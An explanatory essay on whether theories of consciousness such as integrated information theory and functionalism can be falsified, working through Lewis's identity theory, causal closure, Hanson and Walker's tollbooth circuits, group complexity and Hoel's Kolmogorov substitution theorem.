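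According to the essay, the complaint about experience is better than the one about temperature only if two premises hold. The first is that experience is something beyond its observable causal role. The second is that physics is causally closed with respect to experience, so experience never causes a report or anything else we can observe. The essay accepts that Kleiner and Hoel have found a serious problem for anyone who holds both premises and wants a falsifiable theory, but it criticizes them for giving no argument for the premises. If experience had no effects, it is unclear how anyone could know that it exists.

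The idea that temperature is whatever plays a certain role comes from the philosopher David Lewis. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) imagines a detective who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, and describes what each of them did. The listeners know nothing about X except X's part in the story. If they later learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did these things, and that nobody else fits, they have to conclude that X is Plum. This conclusion follows from what "X" means and what Plum did, so they don't adopt it for its simplicity or convenience.

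Lewis treats words for mental states in the same way. The story is common-sense psychology, the platitudes everyone knows about how mental states, stimuli and movements cause one another. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- By definition, pain is the state that plays a certain causal role.
- Neuroscientists discover that a certain neural state plays this role.
- Therefore, pain is that neural state.

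Lewis had already made the argument in 1966, in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, using the example of a bicycle's combination lock. Being unlocked is the state that typically results from setting the combination and typically makes the lock open when someone pulls it. The lock contains a row of slotted discs, and the alignment of the slots has exactly these causes and effects. So for these locks, being unlocked is having the slots aligned.

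The qualifier "for these locks" limits what a substitution can refute. An electronic lock that opens just as reliably without any slots refutes the claim that every unlocked lock has aligned slots, but not the claim about bicycle locks, which anyone can test by taking one apart. Lewis similarly allows that different neural states might play the role of pain in different species. On his view, a system that saw the masked word without ignition would refute the ignition theory as a universal law, but seeing the word could still be ignition in humans.

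Lewis also accepts causal closure, since he assumes that physics can in principle explain every physical event. Experiences by definition have physical effects, such as speech, so he concludes that they must be physical states. Closure therefore rules out experiences causing reports only if experiences are something over and above the physical. If an experience is a brain state, it can cause someone to say "yes" without any gap in the physical explanation.

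The main dispute is whether a causal role captures what we mean by "experience". Lewis does not claim to prove that it does, but he points out that many philosophers have found behaviourism plausible and that the platitudes about mental states seem true by definition, as one would expect if he were right. By contrast, *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) calls it logically consistent, given present knowledge, to imagine a universe with the same physical history but different experiences or none. Few people would say this about temperature. A gas whose molecules moved exactly as before would still burn paper, and it would be odd to call it cold. But our ability to imagine a brain without experience might only show how little we know about brains.

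### Hoel's reply

In his comment under the essay, Hoel called this use of definitions a "shell game". He argued that the essay uses a reasonable-sounding phrase, "deny consciousness a causal role", to mean not believing in interactionist dualism, the view that a non-physical mind acts on the brain. Hoel said he and Kleiner do not deny consciousness the kind of causal role it has in IIT or global workspace theory. IIT comes close to identifying consciousness with causation, and the argument still applies to it. He added that a proof that ruled out every theory except illusionism and interactionist dualism would be "pretty darn powerful".

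Hoel is right about IIT. The proof of the first horn depends on whether the internal data can change while the reports stay the same, and unfolding a network changes Φ without changing the reports. It makes no difference whether Φ helped to cause the original network's reports.

But this reply undermines the explanation of why temperature is different. If experience has the causal role that ignition has in global workspace theory, reports do depend on experience, and the diagram needs an arrow from E to O. Kleiner and Hoel would then have to point to another difference, such as the lack of an outside instrument. Hoel's choice between illusionism and dualism also leaves out Lewis's view that experiences are real and physical and that they cause behaviour.

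### What closure leaves untested

In *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*, Kleiner and Hartmann (2021) argue that causal closure itself, the assumption that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, makes theories of consciousness untestable. They infer that a theory that respects closure must not alter or add to what present or future natural science determines about physical events.

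Their proof uses the fact that scientists have to store or transmit a measurement result before they can analyse it. A physical state then fixes what the result is, whether it is the magnetisation of a hard disk, the ink on a page or the sound wave of a spoken "yes". Let P_T be the physical events to which a theory T is committed, and P_P the physical events that natural science determines. Let d be the function that gives the data stored in an experiment, given a set of physical events. If two theories, T₁ and T₂, both respect closure, then

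d(P_T₁) = d(P_P) = d(P_T₂).

Both theories therefore allow the same results in every experiment to which they apply, so no experiment can distinguish them. Kleiner and Hartmann conclude that closure is an unscientific assumption. They apply the result to global workspace theory, higher-order theory, attention schema theory, illusionism and IIT, whose mathematics assigns experiences to physical states without changing the physics.

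This seems to conflict with the experiment by Ferrante and colleagues, in which the prefrontal bursts expected by supporters of global workspace theory did not appear. Kleiner and Hartmann accept that a theory may be wrong about physical events and that experiments can reveal this. On their definition, however, a theory that predicts a burst where there is none contradicts natural science and so violates closure, even if it mentions only ordinary neural causes. The theorem therefore covers only theories whose claims about the brain agree with natural science. This is much narrower than the claim that experiments cannot test any theory that assumes closure.

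Within these limits, the theorem identifies a real problem. Suppose two researchers agree about everything that happens in a participant's brain during the masked-word experiment, including early feedback in the visual areas, then ignition and then the answer "yes". One thinks the experience begins with the feedback, and the other thinks it begins with ignition. They expect the same recordings and the same answer, so more data of this kind will not settle their disagreement. Lewis could say that the experience is whichever event plays the role common-sense psychology gives to seeing. Someone who thinks experience is more than a causal role cannot settle the question this way.

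Kleiner and Hartmann also explain why their result does not apply to temperature, but they do not rely on the diagrams. Experiments on temperature test thermodynamics, which has its own laws and does not mention molecules. Statistical physics then connects these laws to the microscopic world. For a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings at temperature T, the probability of a microscopic state with energy E is proportional to

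e^(−E/kT),

where k is a constant. A physicist who proposed a different microscopic account of temperature would have to change these probabilities as well, or the laws of thermodynamics would no longer come out right. Rival theories of temperature therefore disagree about the molecules, and experiments can decide between them.

This is a better explanation than the missing arrow, but it also depends on what experience is. Lewis's platitudes could define mental states the way the laws of thermodynamics define temperature. If pain by definition makes people wince and pull away, two researchers who identify it with different brain states disagree about what causes the wincing, which they can test. The platitudes are much vaguer than the laws of thermodynamics, though, and may not single out one brain state.

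Kleiner and Hartmann think the result leaves two possibilities. Experimenters may be tacitly assuming that consciousness changes natural science's account of the brain, in which case theorists should state how. If experimenters are not assuming this, the conclusions they have drawn from their experiments are in doubt.

### If experience changes the physics

Kleiner and Hoel see denying closure as one of only two ways out of their dilemma. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019) treats closure as an optional assumption. Closure holds in a model of consciousness if the model allows exactly the same physical histories as the physical theory it builds on. A theory without closure implies that some conscious systems behave differently than physics alone would predict.

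For example, suppose physics predicts from the complete state of a brain that a neuron will stay silent, but a theory implies that seeing the word makes that neuron fire. Researchers could test this by recording from the neuron, without inferring anything from the participant's answer. Substitutes would no longer be a problem, because if the theory implies that a feed-forward copy has no experience, it predicts that the copy follows ordinary physics, and researchers could check this too.

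In practice, nobody can calculate what a neuron in a living brain will do from physics alone, so an unexpected spike would usually mean that the calculation had left something out. Even a real anomaly would not show that consciousness was responsible. Researchers would have to show that the anomaly accompanies experience, for instance that it disappears in dreamless sleep, which would again require reports.

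In *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*, Kleiner and Ludwig (2023) call consciousness dynamically relevant if a system's states develop differently with it than without it. They argue that experiments on consciousness presuppose dynamical relevance, whether or not consciousness is physical. They conclude that if consciousness is dynamically relevant, AI systems are not conscious, because manufacturers verify that processors follow a fixed computational theory, and they suppress deviations from it. Hoel cites their paper in his reply to argue that interactionist dualism would rule out conscious language models anyway.

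In *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, Chalmers and McQueen (2021) develop a theory that denies closure. In quantum mechanics, a system can be in a superposition, a combination of several possible states, and on some accounts it later collapses into one of them. Their theory combines IIT with a mathematical model of collapse in which consciousness causes the collapse. Simple versions fail because of the quantum Zeno effect, in which constant measurement stops a system from changing. More complex versions are compatible with the evidence so far, and experiments with quantum computers could in principle test them.

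If such an experiment found that collapse depends on Φ, this would be a major discovery in physics, but it would not show whether consciousness causes the collapse or Φ does so with or without experience. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* favours new physical laws for consciousness, partly because of William James's argument that consciousness cannot be a mere by-product of the brain. But it acknowledges that current physics describes living creatures very well, without dramatic anomalies, so any new effects would have to be very subtle.

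## Does the verdict depend on the level of description?

A feed-forward copy of a brain would need vastly more parts than the original, so a defender of IIT can say that the two differ in more than feedback. Hanson and Walker avoid this difference by designing two small circuits that have the same number of parts, pass through the same sequence of states and produce the same output. Yet Φ is above zero in one and zero in the other. Hanson and Walker conclude that IIT is already refuted if experimenters infer experience from what the circuits do, and untestable if they infer it from how the circuits encode their states.

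### Three ways to describe a machine

The circuits control a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight coins. Hanson and Walker describe it at three levels and take the names of the top two from the philosopher David Chalmers.

| Level | What it specifies | In the tollbooth |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-state automaton (FSA) | Global states and the transitions between them | Eight states, A to H; each coin moves the machine to the next |
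| Combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) | How the states of the parts make up each global state | Three bits, for example 010 for state C |
| Logic gates | The components that update the parts | AND, OR and NOT gates, or NAND gates alone |

Many CSAs can realise the same FSA, and many arrangements of gates can realise the same CSA. A higher-level description leaves out how the machine works but keeps all eight states. In physics, by contrast, a coarser description usually merges states. For example, many arrangements of molecules have the same temperature.

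Hanson and Walker place Φ at the CSA level. Researchers calculate Φ from a table that represents each state of the system as a string of bits and gives the probability of moving from each state to every other. Two circuits with different gates but the same table therefore have the same Φ.

This is true as long as the three bits are the system's only parts. In a physical device the gates are parts too, and IIT requires a search through all scales of space and time for the one with the highest Φ. Hanson and Walker mention this search in the published 2021 version of their paper, but they take the three bits as given in their calculations. The example therefore supports a claim about an abstract three-bit system better than one about a physical device.

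Experimenters usually infer experience from descriptions at the finite-state automaton (FSA) level or above. Being asleep and answering "yes" have no natural binary code, and we can understand an answer without knowing how the speaker's brain encodes it. Input-output behaviour lies above the FSA level, because an FSA also includes internal states that an observer may never see. Hanson and Walker mostly treat the two levels as equivalent, which creates a problem for the measure they propose in place of Φ.

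### The tollbooth

The tollbooth starts in state A. Each coin moves it one state forward, and the eighth returns it to A, which lifts the barrier. Three bits have exactly eight combinations, so neither circuit has any unused memory states. Both circuits use 000 for state A, so the barrier's motor responds to the same signal in each.

| Coins so far | State | Circuit with feedback | Feed-forward circuit |
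|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | B | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | C | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | D | 101 | 110 |
| 4 | E | 111 | 001 |
| 5 | F | 011 | 101 |
| 6 | G | 001 | 011 |
| 7 | H | 100 | 111 |

Hanson and Walker chose the codes for the feedback circuit at random, and the codes determine how the bits depend on one another. For example, C (010) and F (011) differ only in the third bit. The next coin takes C to 101 and F to 001, so the new value of the first bit depends on the third bit.

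The third bit also depends on the first. B (110) and C (010) differ only in the first bit. The next coin takes B to 010 and C to 101, so the third bit becomes 0 after B and 1 after C. Influence runs in both directions, which is what feedback means here. Hanson and Walker used PyPhi, the standard software for calculating Φ, and found that Φ was above zero in every state.

The feed-forward circuit counts in ordinary binary, with the digits in reverse order. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the current bits and a prime marks the value after the next coin, its rules are

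q₁′ = NOT q₁

q₂′ = q₂ XOR q₁

q₃′ = q₃ XOR (q₁ AND q₂)

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The first bit flips with every coin. The second flips when the machine leaves B, D, F or H, which are the four states whose first bit is 1. The third flips only when the machine leaves D (110) or H (111), the two states that begin with 11. Each bit depends on its own value and on earlier bits, but never on a later one, so Φ is zero in every state. (The methods section of Hanson and Walker's preprint lists a different rule for the third bit, which can't be right, because it would send the machine from C straight to H.)

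With A fixed at 000, there are 7! = 5,040 ways to assign the other seven codes, and all of them count coins equally well. Only 96 give a strictly feed-forward circuit. The first bit in the chain has to flip with every coin, the second then has two possible rules and the third has eight, and the three bits can be arranged in six orders, which gives 2 × 8 × 6 = 96. Codes picked at random would therefore almost always give a circuit with some feedback.

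Supporters of IIT accept that such circuits exist. Albantakis and Tononi (2019), in *Causal Composition*, studied all 40,320 reversible three-bit systems, including those that cycle through all eight states. Using a simplified version of Φ, they found that systems with equivalent global behaviour can differ in how integrated they are and that some are not integrated at all. In their view, a description of the global states leaves out what the parts specify about one another.

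*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* applies the current version of the theory to an eight-coin tollbooth with three possible circuits. All three are in state 100 and move to 010 with the next coin. Two of the circuits are integrated, with Φ values of 21.01 and 3.64. The third is feed-forward and splits into three complexes, the units to which IIT assigns experiences, each with a low Φ. In this version of IIT, the feed-forward circuit as a whole has no experience, but its parts have very simple ones. The difference between the two integrated circuits shows that changing a circuit can change IIT's prediction without removing feedback or altering how the machine counts.

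### Where the feed-forward codes come from

To find the feed-forward codes, Hanson and Walker group the states into blocks whose members move together. They start with {A, C, E, G} and {B, D, F, H}. Every coin takes all the states in one block to the other, so a single bit can track the block on its own. They then split each block in half, into {A, E}, {C, G}, {B, F} and {D, H}. The states in each of these smaller blocks also move together, for example from {A, E} to {B, F}. A second bit records which half the machine is in, and a third identifies the individual state.

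The method is closely related to a theorem that Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published in 1965. Roughly, the theorem is that every finite automaton can be broken down into permutation automata and reset automata, connected in a cascade where influence runs in only one direction (Zimmermann, 2020, *On Krohn-Rhodes Theory for Semiautomata*). A permutation automaton rearranges its states without merging any, as a counter does. A reset automaton can go to a particular state whatever state it was in before. *"More Is Different" in Neural Circuits* (2026) compares the theorem to factorising a number into primes.

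In *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, Hanson and Walker (2019) had already concluded from the theorem that every system with positive Φ has a feed-forward counterpart whose Φ is zero. This conclusion is too strong if the parts are bits.

Suppose the tollbooth charged three coins. In a feed-forward chain of bits, the first bit depends only on itself, so as coins keep arriving it either settles on one value or alternates. The second bit then settles into a pattern that repeats every one, two or four coins, and each further bit can at most double the cycle's length. The length is always a power of two, so the chain cannot count in threes indefinitely.

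The Krohn–Rhodes theorem still covers this machine, because it allows components with more than two states. *Effective Theories for Circuits and Automata* (2011) gives an example in which one component counts in threes. But building such a component from bits requires feedback between the bits, and IIT may give the component a positive Φ. A strictly feed-forward version would have to be unrolled, like the networks discussed earlier, and would work only for a limited number of coins.

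Even when a feed-forward version exists, it may have to be larger. Hanson and Walker acknowledge in the 2019 paper that some eight-state computations use the full capacity of three bits and need feedback at that size. A feed-forward copy of the same size is possible only if the machine's transitions are very symmetrical, as they are in counting to eight. They know of no general way to tell in advance whether a machine allows such a copy. A defender of IIT could still point to a difference in size between a brain and its feed-forward copy.

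The 2019 paper also has a smaller, two-bit example. In the original circuit, one bit becomes 1 if both bits were 1, and the other becomes 1 if at least one was. Swapping the codes 01 and 11 gives a circuit in which the first bit keeps its value, so the feedback disappears. The original was supposed to have positive Φ in every state.

Their later work casts doubt on this claim. Hanson and Walker (2023) showed in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* that the third version of IIT often fails to define a single value of Φ. The calculation must select one cause and one effect for each mechanism in the system, but several can be tied, and the result depends on which are chosen. For a pair of connected AND and OR gates like the one in the 2019 example, they found 83 permissible values of Φ, including zero.

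They also recalculated Φ for ten published systems, including their own eight-state counter. For three of the ten, Φ could be either zero or positive. The counter's Φ also had several possible values, including the published 1.7187, but all of them were positive. The contrast between the two tollbooth circuits therefore still holds.

### Refuted at one level, untestable at another

The two circuits have the same description as finite-state automata. An experimenter who infers experience from that level of description or a higher one must infer the same experience for both. IIT predicts a difference, so if the inference is right, IIT must be wrong about at least one of the circuits. Hanson and Walker conclude that IIT is falsified relative to any such inference.

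However, a tollbooth doesn't report any experience. If the experimenter infers nothing about its experience, there is no mismatch by Kleiner and Hoel's definition, which requires an inference. If the experimenter infers that neither circuit has any experience, IIT is wrong about the one with feedback, but the only evidence against it is our confidence that coin counters feel nothing. A machine whose behaviour justified inferring an experience would be far more complicated, and might not have a feed-forward copy of the same size. The tollbooth makes the logic of a substitution easy to check, but it adds little evidence against IIT.

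The other half of the verdict concerns inferences at the CSA level or below, where the circuits do differ. An experimenter could therefore in principle infer different experiences. But according to Hanson and Walker, the circuits differ only in which combination of bits stands for which state, and nothing we know about experience suggests that this matters. A supporter of IIT would have to assume that it does, which is the claim under test. Φ would then serve as both the prediction and the inference, so the two could never disagree.

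The bits are physical parts, so an engineer can tell the circuits apart by changing a single bit, even though Hanson and Walker describe the difference as a permutation of labels. Both circuits use 010 for state C, which they reach after two coins. If the engineer then forces the third bit to 1, both circuits are in 011. This is state G in the feed-forward circuit, where the barrier lifts after two more coins, but state F in the feedback circuit, where it lifts after three. The circuits therefore behave alike only if coins are their sole input. If the engineer may also flip single bits, even their FSA descriptions differ.

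This shows that an experimenter could observe something besides Φ at the CSA level and base an inference on it, though it doesn't show that the circuits have different experiences.

### Does an internal inference have to use Φ?

An inference can use internal states without using Φ. For example, an experimenter could count the bit changes over a full cycle of eight coins. There are 12 in the feedback circuit and 14 in the feed-forward one. If the experimenter took more changes as a sign of more experience, they would rank the circuits in the opposite order from IIT. There is no reason to adopt this rule, but it works at the CSA level and can contradict Φ, so inferences at that level don't make IIT unfalsifiable as a matter of logic.

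Neural complexity, which Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed before Tononi and colleagues introduced Φ, is a less arbitrary example. *Consciousness and complexity* explains that it measures integration and differentiation together because neither is enough alone. During an unconscious seizure, for example, large parts of the brain act in unison but in a stereotyped way. Neural complexity is based on how much information the parts of a system share.

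Over many full cycles, each tollbooth circuit spends equal time in all eight combinations of bits. Knowing two of the bits at a given moment therefore gives no information about the third, and neural complexity is zero in both circuits. An experimenter who relied on neural complexity would infer the same level of experience for both, and IIT would be wrong about at least one. This inference uses the states of individual bits, so it belongs to the CSA level, where Hanson and Walker say IIT cannot be falsified.

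Their conclusion also needs the premise that no internal measure except Φ could be a good guide to experience. They come close to stating it when they write that, apart from behaviour such as sleep and verbal report, it is hard to imagine what could support an inference without also serving as a prediction. This is plausible for coin counters, since nobody knows how to check neural complexity against what a coin counter might experience.

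The premise is less plausible for people, because researchers can check an internal measure against reports, as they have done with the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. If such a measure and Φ disagreed about a sleeping person, that would count against IIT, even though the inference was based on brain activity. So the tollbooth example shows only that we lack a good way to infer experience from the inner workings of simple machines, not that IIT is unfalsifiable at this level.

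In the preprint of their paper, Hanson and Walker claimed to have proved an *a priori* falsification of IIT as a scientific theory. In the published version, they limit this claim to inferences at the FSA level. They add that a scientist can always reject the inference instead of the prediction, and that no inference is independent of theory, because inferring experience from behaviour already assumes a connection between the two.

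The published version also allows that an unfalsifiable theory may still be scientific if its principles connect with other ideas and remain exposed to observation in some way. Hanson and Walker doubt that IIT meets this condition, because they think whether Φ is present makes no observable difference beyond the internal codes. *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (2025), an editorial in *Nature Neuroscience*, goes further and argues that IIT is unscientific because its core claims can't be tested even in principle. The tollbooth example doesn't establish this, because it leaves open whether researchers could justify an internal measure other than Φ.

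### The invariance rule

Hanson and Walker draw a general rule from the example. If a change to a system makes no difference to what the experimenter infers, it must make no difference to what the theory predicts. In the notation of the formal model, if p and p′ are the same at the level where the inference takes place, then

pred(obs(p)) = pred(obs(p′)).

A substitution at that level cannot falsify a theory that satisfies this rule. Φ violates the rule for inferences from behaviour, because two of the 5,040 possible encodings can give different values of Φ.

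The rule forbids the changes in prediction that independence makes possible, yet the published version describes the rule as satisfying Kleiner and Hoel's definition of independence.

The rule is also stricter than it needs to be, since it forbids any change in the prediction, even when the old and new predictions overlap. A theory can also satisfy the rule and still be false. For example, if a theory predicts that nothing that talks has experience, no substitution will change its predictions, but every conversation will be evidence against it.

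### Group complexity

Hanson and Walker propose group complexity as an example of a measure that obeys the rule. They calculate it from a Krohn–Rhodes decomposition, which removes any feedback before the measurement. Any two circuits with the same FSA description get the same score.

They describe group complexity as the number of resets in the decomposition, but the standard definition is the smallest number of groups that any such decomposition needs (Margolis, Rhodes and Schilling, 2024, *Decidability of Krohn–Rhodes complexity for all finite semigroups and automata*). A group here is a collection of reversible operations, such as the turns of a dial. The components between the groups, which include resets, don't count towards group complexity.

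On the standard definition, both tollbooth circuits score one. Inserting coins moves each circuit through a cycle of eight states, which takes a single group. On Hanson and Walker's description, both would score zero, because counting requires no resets. The circuits tie under both definitions, but the definitions would rank other machines differently.

Under the standard definition, an eight-state machine can have a value of at most seven on this measure. When Hanson and Walker proposed the measure, nobody knew whether a general method for calculating it existed. Margolis and colleagues proved in 2024 that one does, settling a question that had been open for more than fifty years.

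Hanson and Walker argue that a theory based on group complexity could be tested. If the group complexity of a system rose when it fell asleep, this would contradict the usual inference that sleep brings less experience. But group complexity describes a machine's whole pattern of transitions, so it doesn't change as the machine moves from one state to another. Researchers would have to model the waking brain and the sleeping brain as two different machines, and the result could depend on how they separated the two. Hanson and Walker also concede that a single number seems far too simple to capture what an experience is like.

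A more serious problem is that group complexity is guaranteed to stay the same only under changes below the FSA level, whereas experimenters infer experience from behaviour, which lies above it. Suppose a lamp has an "on" button and an "off" button. Its only memory is which button someone pressed last, so it needs resets but no groups, and its group complexity is zero. Adding a hidden bit that flips with every press and is connected to nothing else would raise the group complexity to one without changing how the lamp works. If a theory measured consciousness by group complexity, adding this bit would be a substitution.

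Unrolling has the same effect on the tollbooth. Instead of a cycle of eight states, the machine could have a chain of 8,001 states, lift the barrier at every eighth one and stop at the end. It would serve a thousand cars just as the original does. The chain never returns to an earlier state, so it needs no groups, and, as *The Margolis-Rhodes Monoid of a Graph* (2026) notes, machines of this kind have a complexity of zero. The original tollbooth has a complexity of one. The unfolding argument therefore works against group complexity too, at least for machines that run for a limited time.

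Hanson and Walker could respond by calculating group complexity only for the smallest automaton that produces a given behaviour. This would remove the lamp's hidden bit. But a machine's complete input-output behaviour determines its smallest automaton, so an experimenter who knew that behaviour could work out the theory's prediction without opening the machine. This brings back the second horn of the dilemma.

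## Do theories based on function escape?

Doerig and colleagues thought that functional theories were safe from the unfolding argument, and Kleiner and Hoel disagreed. The disagreement is partly due to the word "function", which people in this debate use in at least three ways.

### Three kinds of functionalism

Functionalists hold that a mental state consists in its causal relations to sensory inputs, to behaviour and to other mental states. *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness* (2025) quotes a definition of this sort from Ned Block. That definition does not specify how much two systems must have in common to count as functionally the same.

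For two systems to count as functionally the same, input-output functionalism requires only that they give the same outputs for the same inputs. State functionalism requires that they also pass through corresponding abstract states, as described at the level of a finite-state automaton (FSA). Algorithmic functionalism requires that they follow the same procedure, or that their parts affect one another in the same pattern, which Chalmers calls causal topology. The two tollbooth circuits are the same under input-output and state functionalism, but their bits affect one another differently.

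Computer scientists similarly call two programs extensionally equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and intensionally equivalent if they also compute those outputs in the same way. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the classic proofs that different models of computation are equally powerful establish only extensional equivalence. So when Kleiner and Hoel argue that a Turing machine could replace a brain because it can perform universal computation, they show at most that the two could have the same inputs and outputs.

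Computational functionalism is the narrower view that the roles that define mental states are computational. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) attributes much confusion in the literature to equating it with functionalism in general.

### Ganesh's proof

Ganesh defends state functionalism under the name "Level-1 functionalism". The defence begins by dividing variations, which change a system's internal data but keep its report, into two types. In a Type-1 variation, the old and new predictions overlap:

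o_i ≠ o_i′, but pred(o) ∩ pred(o′) ≠ ∅.

In a Type-2 variation, they have nothing in common:

o_i ≠ o_i′, and pred(o) ∩ pred(o′) = ∅.

Only Type-2 variations force a mismatch. Ganesh therefore restates the theorem: if the two kinds of data are independent under a Type-2 variation, then either every inference is wrong or the theory is already false. Strictly, this conclusion needs a Type-2 variation for each report, since a single variation affects only one report.

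Kleiner and Hoel's theorem was valid without the correction. Their definition of independence allows any internal data to replace any other, so for a minimally informative theory some replacements must be Type 2. But Ganesh is right that finding another network with the same outputs does not establish independence in this sense, because one also has to check what the theory predicts for the new network. Adding hidden nodes could be a Type 2 variation if a theory made experience depend on their number, but it would be Type 1 for a state functionalist.

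Ganesh illustrates this with the tollbooth. After seven coins, both circuits are in state H, which the feedback circuit stores as 100 and the feed-forward circuit as 111. A state functionalist first translates the bits into an abstract state, using a map called abs, and then makes a prediction from that state, using a map called pred′. With subscripts for the two circuits,

pred(100_feedback) = pred′(H) = pred(111_feed-forward).

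Replacing one circuit with the other is therefore a Type-1 variation and produces no mismatch. The translation requires the circuit's full transition table as well as its current bits, because 111 stands for state E in the feedback circuit.

The general proof works by contradiction. Suppose that some variation preserves every output for every input but leads to an incompatible prediction. Ganesh argues that, because the outputs are all the same, each internal state of the original has a counterpart in the replacement that takes the same inputs to the same outputs. Counterparts are by definition the same functional state, and a Level-1 theory predicts the same experience for both. The predictions are therefore compatible, which contradicts the assumption.

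This argument works only if states count as the same whenever they lead to the same behaviour. A tollbooth that counts to sixteen and lifts its barrier at the eighth and sixteenth coins behaves exactly like the original but has twice as many states. Under Ganesh's definition, the state after one coin and the state after nine are equivalent. The proof would not cover a theory that treated them as different, and the larger tollbooth could serve as a substitution against that theory.

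Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, give a precise version of the definition. They describe a state x by the output it leads to after every possible sequence of inputs w:

b_x(w) = o(δ*(x, w)).

Here δ*(x, w) is the state that the system reaches from x after the inputs w, and o gives the output in that state. The states x and y are equivalent if b_x(w) = b_y(w) for every w. Merging equivalent states reduces the sixteen-state tollbooth to the eight-state one. Any two systems with the same complete input-output behaviour have the same structure once their equivalent states are merged.

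This supports Ganesh's proof, but it also removes most of the difference between state functionalism and input-output functionalism. A look-up table that covered every possible sequence of inputs would count as equivalent to the person it copied. Kanai and Ma find this conclusion coherent, but they think it probably leaves out internal differences that matter for consciousness.

### What counts as the report?

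In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel replies that Ganesh has only moved to the second horn of the dilemma. He calls the view "a kind of global I/O functionalism", whose predictions can never conflict with the inferences.

Ganesh had tried to rule this out by arguing that the prediction data are not contained in the report, because an output usually doesn't reveal the state behind it. The tollbooth's barrier stays down in seven of the eight states, so someone who sees it down cannot tell whether the machine has received two coins or five. Ganesh compares the report to a thermometer reading, which is a coarse summary of the molecules' speeds, and notes that Kleiner and Hoel do not object to thermometers.

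But this defence and the proof rely on different inference data. The defence uses a single output, while the proof fails unless the data include the outputs for all possible inputs. If the experimenter sees only that the barrier is down, the machine could be in the state after two coins or the state after five. A state functionalist may predict incompatible experiences for the two, and replacing one state with the other is then a substitution. If the experimenter instead knows everything the machine would do from now on, there is no such substitution, and Ganesh avoids the first horn. But this knowledge also determines the functional state, so he can avoid the second horn only by returning to a single output.

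### The shortest program

Hoel's Kolmogorov Substitution Theorem is meant to apply to functional theories however their defenders respond. It replaces one program with another rather than one machine with another.

A function is computable if some program gives the right output for every input. Many programs can compute the same function f. Hoel calls the shortest K(f), after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who used the length of the shortest program to measure information. Which program is shortest depends on the programming language, and several may tie, so K(f) is well defined only after someone has chosen a language and a rule for breaking ties. There is no general method for finding K(f), because one would have to rule out every shorter program and cannot always tell whether a running program will ever finish. However, the theorem requires only that K(f) exists.

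The proof has four steps:

1. For any computable function f, the shortest program K(f) exists and depends only on f.
2. Let N be the program from which a theory makes its predictions, and let f be the function that N computes. N and K(f) then have the same inputs and outputs.
3. If the theory makes different predictions for N and K(f), it is falsified, because the inferences are the same for both.
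4. If the theory always makes the same predictions for N and K(f), anyone could derive them from K(f) without knowing anything about N. The original program is then irrelevant, and the theory is trivial.

Any other program for f would work in the third step. The shortest program matters in the fourth step, where Hoel needs a point of comparison that depends only on f.

### Two ways to sort a list

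Hoel gives sorting as an example of different programs doing the same job. Bubble sort goes through a list repeatedly, comparing neighbours and swapping any that are in the wrong order. Merge sort splits the list into two parts, sorts each part, and combines them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the numbers at the front of each part. The table shows how each program sorts the list 4, 1, 3, 2.

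| Comparisons so far | Bubble sort | Merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 1 3 2 | 4 1 3 2 |
| 1 | 1 4 3 2 | 1 4 and 3 2 |
| 2 | 1 3 4 2 | 1 4 and 2 3 |
| 3 | 1 3 2 4 | combined so far: 1 |
| 4 | 1 3 2 4 | combined so far: 1 2 |
| 5 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 |
| 6 | 1 2 3 4 | (finished) |

A sorted list isn't a report of an experience. So suppose that each program also prints "I noticed that the numbers were out of order" whenever the original list was unsorted, and that an experimenter trusts this sentence. The experimenter then infers that both programs had the same experience.

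Suppose that, according to some theory, a program notices something only if it works on separate parts and then combines the results. This theory implies that merge sort noticed the disorder and bubble sort did not, which contradicts the experimenter's conclusion about bubble sort. This is the third step of the theorem, with bubble sort in place of the shortest program. Bubble sort usually takes less code than merge sort, but an even shorter program may exist.

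According to a rival theory, any program that turns unsorted lists into sorted ones and prints the sentence at the right times has noticed the disorder. The theory makes the same prediction for bubble sort, merge sort and K(f), so the fourth step implies that the theory is trivial.

The programs do differ in speed. For a list of a thousand numbers, this version of bubble sort makes 499,500 comparisons, while merge sort needs at most 8,977. If the experimenter times the answers, merge sort can match bubble sort by waiting, but the reverse requires faster hardware.

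### Testing the third step

The third step assumes that a report is equally good evidence in every system that gives it. An algorithmic functionalist could reject this and maintain that merge sort noticed the disorder while bubble sort merely printed the sentence. But functionalists have fewer grounds for this distinction than other theorists. They can't dismiss bubble sort's report because of its hardware, since both programs can run on the same computer and functionalists usually think the material doesn't matter. If the only relevant difference is the algorithm, dismissing the report because of the algorithm assumes the theory under test.

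The step also treats any difference between predictions as a falsification, whereas the formal model counts one only when the predictions have nothing in common. Hoel argues that in higher-order theory, for example, an exact ranking of a system's representations should differ between N and K(f). Even if it does, the theory could still predict that both programs see red.

### Same source, different answers

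The fourth step has a more serious gap. If a theory makes the same prediction for every program that computes f, its predictions depend only on f. The experimenter's inferences also depend on f, so Hoel concludes that the two can never differ. But they may depend on f in different ways:

prediction = g(f), inference = h(f).

The theorem gives no reason why g and h should be the same.

Group complexity, the measure that Hanson and Walker proposed in place of Φ, provides a counterexample. It is roughly the number of reversible components that a machine needs, and it depends only on f if we always calculate it for the smallest automaton with a given behaviour. We can invent a theory in which a machine is conscious if and only if its group complexity is at least one.

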